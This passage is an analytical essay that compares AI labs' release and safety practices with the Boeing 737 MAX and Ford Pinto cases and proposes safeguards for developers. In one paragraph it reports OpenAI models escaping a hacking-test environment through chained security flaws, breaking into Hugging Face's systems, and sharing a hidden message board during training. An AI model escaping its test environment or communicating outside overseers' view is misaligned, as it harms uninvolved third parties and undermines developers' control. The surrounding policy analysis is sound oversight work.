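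In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Gemini 3 can't have caused that, because it did not exist yet. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, since OpenAI has automated many of its tests to keep up with more frequent releases. But automation also makes it easier to release models more often, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the company cut wasted time or useful time.

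In both AI cases the incumbent hurried, but the public evidence does not link the hurry to a serious injury. That evidence is about as limited as what an investigator could have learned about the MAX from newspapers in 2016, before the plane entered service.

### Practices that resemble Boeing's

Boeing won approval for the MAX as a changed 737, under a rule that dealt badly with many changes at once. AI developers similarly have to decide how much new safety review an updated model needs. OpenAI's published safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out which tests and safeguards every leading model needs before release. But if a model has tested below the "High" level of danger, versions that OpenAI makes by further training or compressing it ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

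This is sensible for a minor update, since testing every one from scratch would waste effort. But it means that nobody looks for a large increase unless someone already suspects one. Small changes also accumulate. If each of ten updates made a model 5 per cent more capable than the last, the tenth would be 63 per cent more capable than the original, though none of the steps would have looked significant. A developer is therefore more likely to notice the total increase if it compares each update with the last model it tested fully, rather than only with the previous update. Boeing's MAX likewise needed to be compared with the original 737, a design from 1967.

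Boeing also told the public in 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA ruled on it. Similarly, when Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, it said the public would have access within weeks, but the disputed risk review did not take place until March. Google had no contract like Boeing's with Southwest, so a delay would have embarrassed it and perhaps lost it users, but would not have brought a penalty. Even so, a reviewer who objects after a company has announced a launch is asking it to break a public commitment.

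MCAS became about four times as powerful after Boeing had studied how pilots would react to it. An AI model can also become more powerful after its tests, sometimes without any change to the model, because people find better ways to instruct it or connect it to new tools. OpenAI acknowledges this by treating any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. It also requires a new review when it changes how people can use a model, for example by letting customers train it further. As written, this policy is better than Boeing's practice in 2016.

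In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The models escaped from the test environment by exploiting a chain of security flaws, according to an OpenAI report cited by Barkett and colleagues. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary on the incident, models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and OpenAI found this out only after the break-in. Unlike Boeing's engineers, who chose to make MCAS stronger, OpenAI seems not to have known what its models could do together.

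The closest parallel is probably self-assessment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Outside experts test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement to the delegated certification of the MAX. OpenAI's arrangement is weaker in one respect, because American law does not require anyone outside the company to approve a model. Boeing's representatives were using the FAA's legal authority, which the agency could take back and later did.

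*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses the MAX to argue for outside checks, and reports that Boeing "self-certified 96% of the parts". That figure is hard to reconcile with the House committee's count that the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the aircraft's certification tasks by late 2016. The paper's main argument, that self-assessment can become self-dealing if employees are afraid to raise concerns, does not depend on the number. Boeing's survey of its own representatives found that some of them had this fear.

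### Outside auditors by the end of 2026

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards are set.

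An auditor's independence depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor. Boeing paid and supervised the people who represented the FAA. An AI company that can replace an auditor who objects to a launch has much the same arrangement.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed one way round this. Governments would set the results they wanted and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The paper cited the MAX as a warning about mixing public and private regulation, and discussed the risk that the private regulators would collude with their customers. The risk is real, since a company that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. But under the plan a government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, which is more than the December agreement seems to offer.

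Anthropic has gone a little further than hiring an auditor. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access at Boeing might have found the email about the pilot who took more than ten seconds, but might not have been able to act on it.

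### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework also states what the company may do if a rival is less careful. Suppose another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of danger, but only under certain conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
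- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

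A reasonable argument supports the clause when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, they will use that model, and OpenAI's stricter safeguards will mostly inconvenience its honest customers. But the argument fails when the danger is that a model itself behaves harmfully, because a second careless company adds to the risk from the first.

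Suppose the rival's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI's has a 1 per cent chance, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 per cent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 5 per cent, the total becomes 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 per cent. OpenAI's risk would still be half its rival's, which meets the last condition, but the world would be more dangerous. The condition about overall risk should forbid this change, but OpenAI's own leaders would apply it, so whether it does depends almost entirely on their honesty.

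OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to see when it relies on it. But there is a less visible route. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough in the first place, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework does not attach the same four conditions to that judgement.

Ford defended the Pinto with such comparisons, both in its recall office and at the Indiana trial. They helped show whether the car was unusually bad, but not whether Ford should have fitted a cheap shield. But Ford had also adopted a rear-impact standard for its 1973 cars before its rivals had one.

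A rule that ties safeguards to a competitor's behaviour looks like drift by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. But OpenAI published the rule before it needed it and attached conditions, whereas Boeing's promise to Southwest was in a private contract. The rest of the revision was mixed. OpenAI moved AI self-improvement out of a broader category on autonomy and into its own, but stopped covering persuasion under the framework. One revision can't show which way a company is moving. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses more concern that the framework is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment at all.

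### A leader that slowed down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Four months later, Anthropic, one of those companies, slowed down alone by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. When Amodei announced the delay, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had just ranked the company's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

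*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions) and better protection against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it was offering to give up half of it.

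That may overstate how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help build the next, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

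Other critics thought the measures were far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. They may be right about how much is needed, but even a small voluntary delay would show that competition does not make all such delays impossible.

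In the race model, only a developer with a comfortable lead can risk being careful. Another commenter on the announcement suggested that Anthropic's lead was safer than it looked, because Chinese developers were falling behind and OpenAI had safety problems of its own. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8 per cent in early trading, though one morning's prices are little guide to the cost of losing customers later.

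Anthropic's lead probably helped it to delay, but does not fully explain the delay. McDonnell Douglas was nine months ahead of Lockheed and still would not fix the DC-10's door properly. Amodei says that careful companies attract better staff and that rivals then copy them. He concedes that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, but points out that at other times it does not. Anthropic had not been overtaken, so its delay is evidence about how leaders behave and much weaker evidence about what it would do from second place.

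### A follower that gave something up

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was behind the leading American companies when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

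Moonshot had no lead over the American companies, so a lead can't explain this. A better explanation may be how it releases its models. In November it published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone could download and run it. A company that keeps its weights private can add a filter later or cut off a customer. Moonshot could do neither to the copies it had given away, so it had to remove the danger before release or leave it in.

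The sacrifice probably also did Moonshot little harm. Few ordinary customers choose a model for its skill at attacking computers. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the other open-weight models, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so Moonshot was ahead in the contest that may have mattered most to it. As a Chinese company with foreign customers, Moonshot might also have wanted to look responsible, although that is a guess.

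Moonshot's choice is a counterexample to the claim that a developer behind its rivals must match them on everything. But 81 per cent is still a high score, and the case does not show that such a developer would give up something its customers wanted. In 1971 Ford refused to spend even a few dollars on something its customers did not know they needed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI models are much easier to change than cars or aircraft. Ford had to bring 1.5 million vehicles back to its dealers, and the American grounding of the MAX lasted twenty months. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. A developer can also correct a fault for every user at once. AI developers therefore lack the excuse of expensive tooling, but easy repair may encourage them to release first and fix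 faults later. Fixes also don't reach existing copies of a model whose weights are public, and they can't undo a successful cyberattack.

AI also has no equivalent of the FAA, which has decades of experience in approving one kind of product. California and the European Union have begun to impose duties on developers, but there is no agreed standard like the one that limits catastrophic failures of an airliner to one in a billion flight hours. Boeing had a demanding standard and misapplied it, but an AI developer may not have one at all, so shortcuts are harder for anyone to recognise, including the developer. Hunt's study of aviation is also a limited guide to AI, because the caution he found depended on strict certification.

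AI failures are harder to trace than those of the 737 MAX. Investigators of the Lion Air crash could count 26 activations of MCAS and measure the pull on the control column. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the causes of a model's errors are hard to locate because its behaviour comes from weights that nobody can read like ordinary software. Investigators of an AI accident would be lucky to find a cause as specific as a single faulty sensor. Developers may learn that something went wrong only after someone else is harmed, as OpenAI apparently did in July.

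Commercial pressure to be careful is likely to be weaker for the AI harms that matter most, because the victims may not be customers. Most of the people killed in Pinto and MAX accidents were inside the car or plane. Passengers could refuse to fly on a MAX and airlines could cancel orders, so Boeing paid heavily for the crashes. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the people at risk from a more serious accident may never have used the model. Someone harmed by an attack that used another person's AI can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription.

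Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies, unlike Ford and Boeing, employ large safety teams and publish warnings about their own products. Awareness of the risks helps but doesn't guarantee safety, since Ford's engineers also knew about the fuel tank problem.

### What an overtaken developer could do differently

**Safeguards should be settled before the expensive commitment.** In early 1969, Ford got a warning from the rebuilt Capris just as it had to start tooling, and it went ahead. For an AI developer, the equivalent moment is just before a large training run, when the plan is easiest to change. Anthropic's delay came at that point, and its timing is a better reason to take it seriously than its length. A company that has just lost its lead will be most tempted to start the next run early, so it should write down beforehand what security and testing the run requires.

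**Developers should reassess a system when it becomes more powerful.** When Boeing approved the stronger MCAS in 2016, it kept relying on reaction times from a different manoeuvre. A developer that gives a model new tools, more time to work independently or contact with other models should repeat the risk assessment as if the system were new. It should also tell everyone who relied on the old assessment about the change. At Boeing, Mark Forkner may not have known about the redesign when he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual.

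A company should not promise customers the result of a review before the review is done. After Boeing promised airlines that their pilots would not need simulator training, its engineers had a reason to avoid any feature that might require more training. An AI company can announce what it is working on without giving a release date, and its contracts with customers can allow delays for safety reasons. Both are harder when a rival has just launched something better, so a company should adopt these policies while it is still ahead.

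**Developers should give the one bad test result the most weight.** Boeing kept a rating for MCAS that suited the quicker test pilot in its simulator, even though another pilot's slow reaction there had been catastrophic. AI developers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Kroll and colleagues warn that this can leave the person with the blame but without real control. Before relying on human supervisors, a developer should test ordinary ones while they are tired and distracted by other alarms, and plan for the slowest.

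**Reviewers should be able to report to someone other than their managers.** The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had no specific duty to tell the agency about the slow reaction, and apparently none did. The new auditors should receive the underlying test results as well as the company's summary, and employees should be able to reach them without going through a manager. Kroll and colleagues note that appointing an official critic does little if coworkers regard the criticism as a formality. Someone must be able to stop a launch, or at least to require whoever overrules an objection to sign that decision.

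An AI developer that releases a model with a known weakness should set a date for fixing it. In an October 1971 memo, Ford put off further changes to the Pinto until the law required them, and Boeing planned to leave a broken warning on most of its MAX fleet for three years. Neither company was racing to launch anything at that point. An AI developer can usually make a fix far sooner than a carmaker could, so it has less excuse for leaving the date open. It could publish the deadline and agree to restrict the model if the fix is late, whatever its rivals have released in the meantime.
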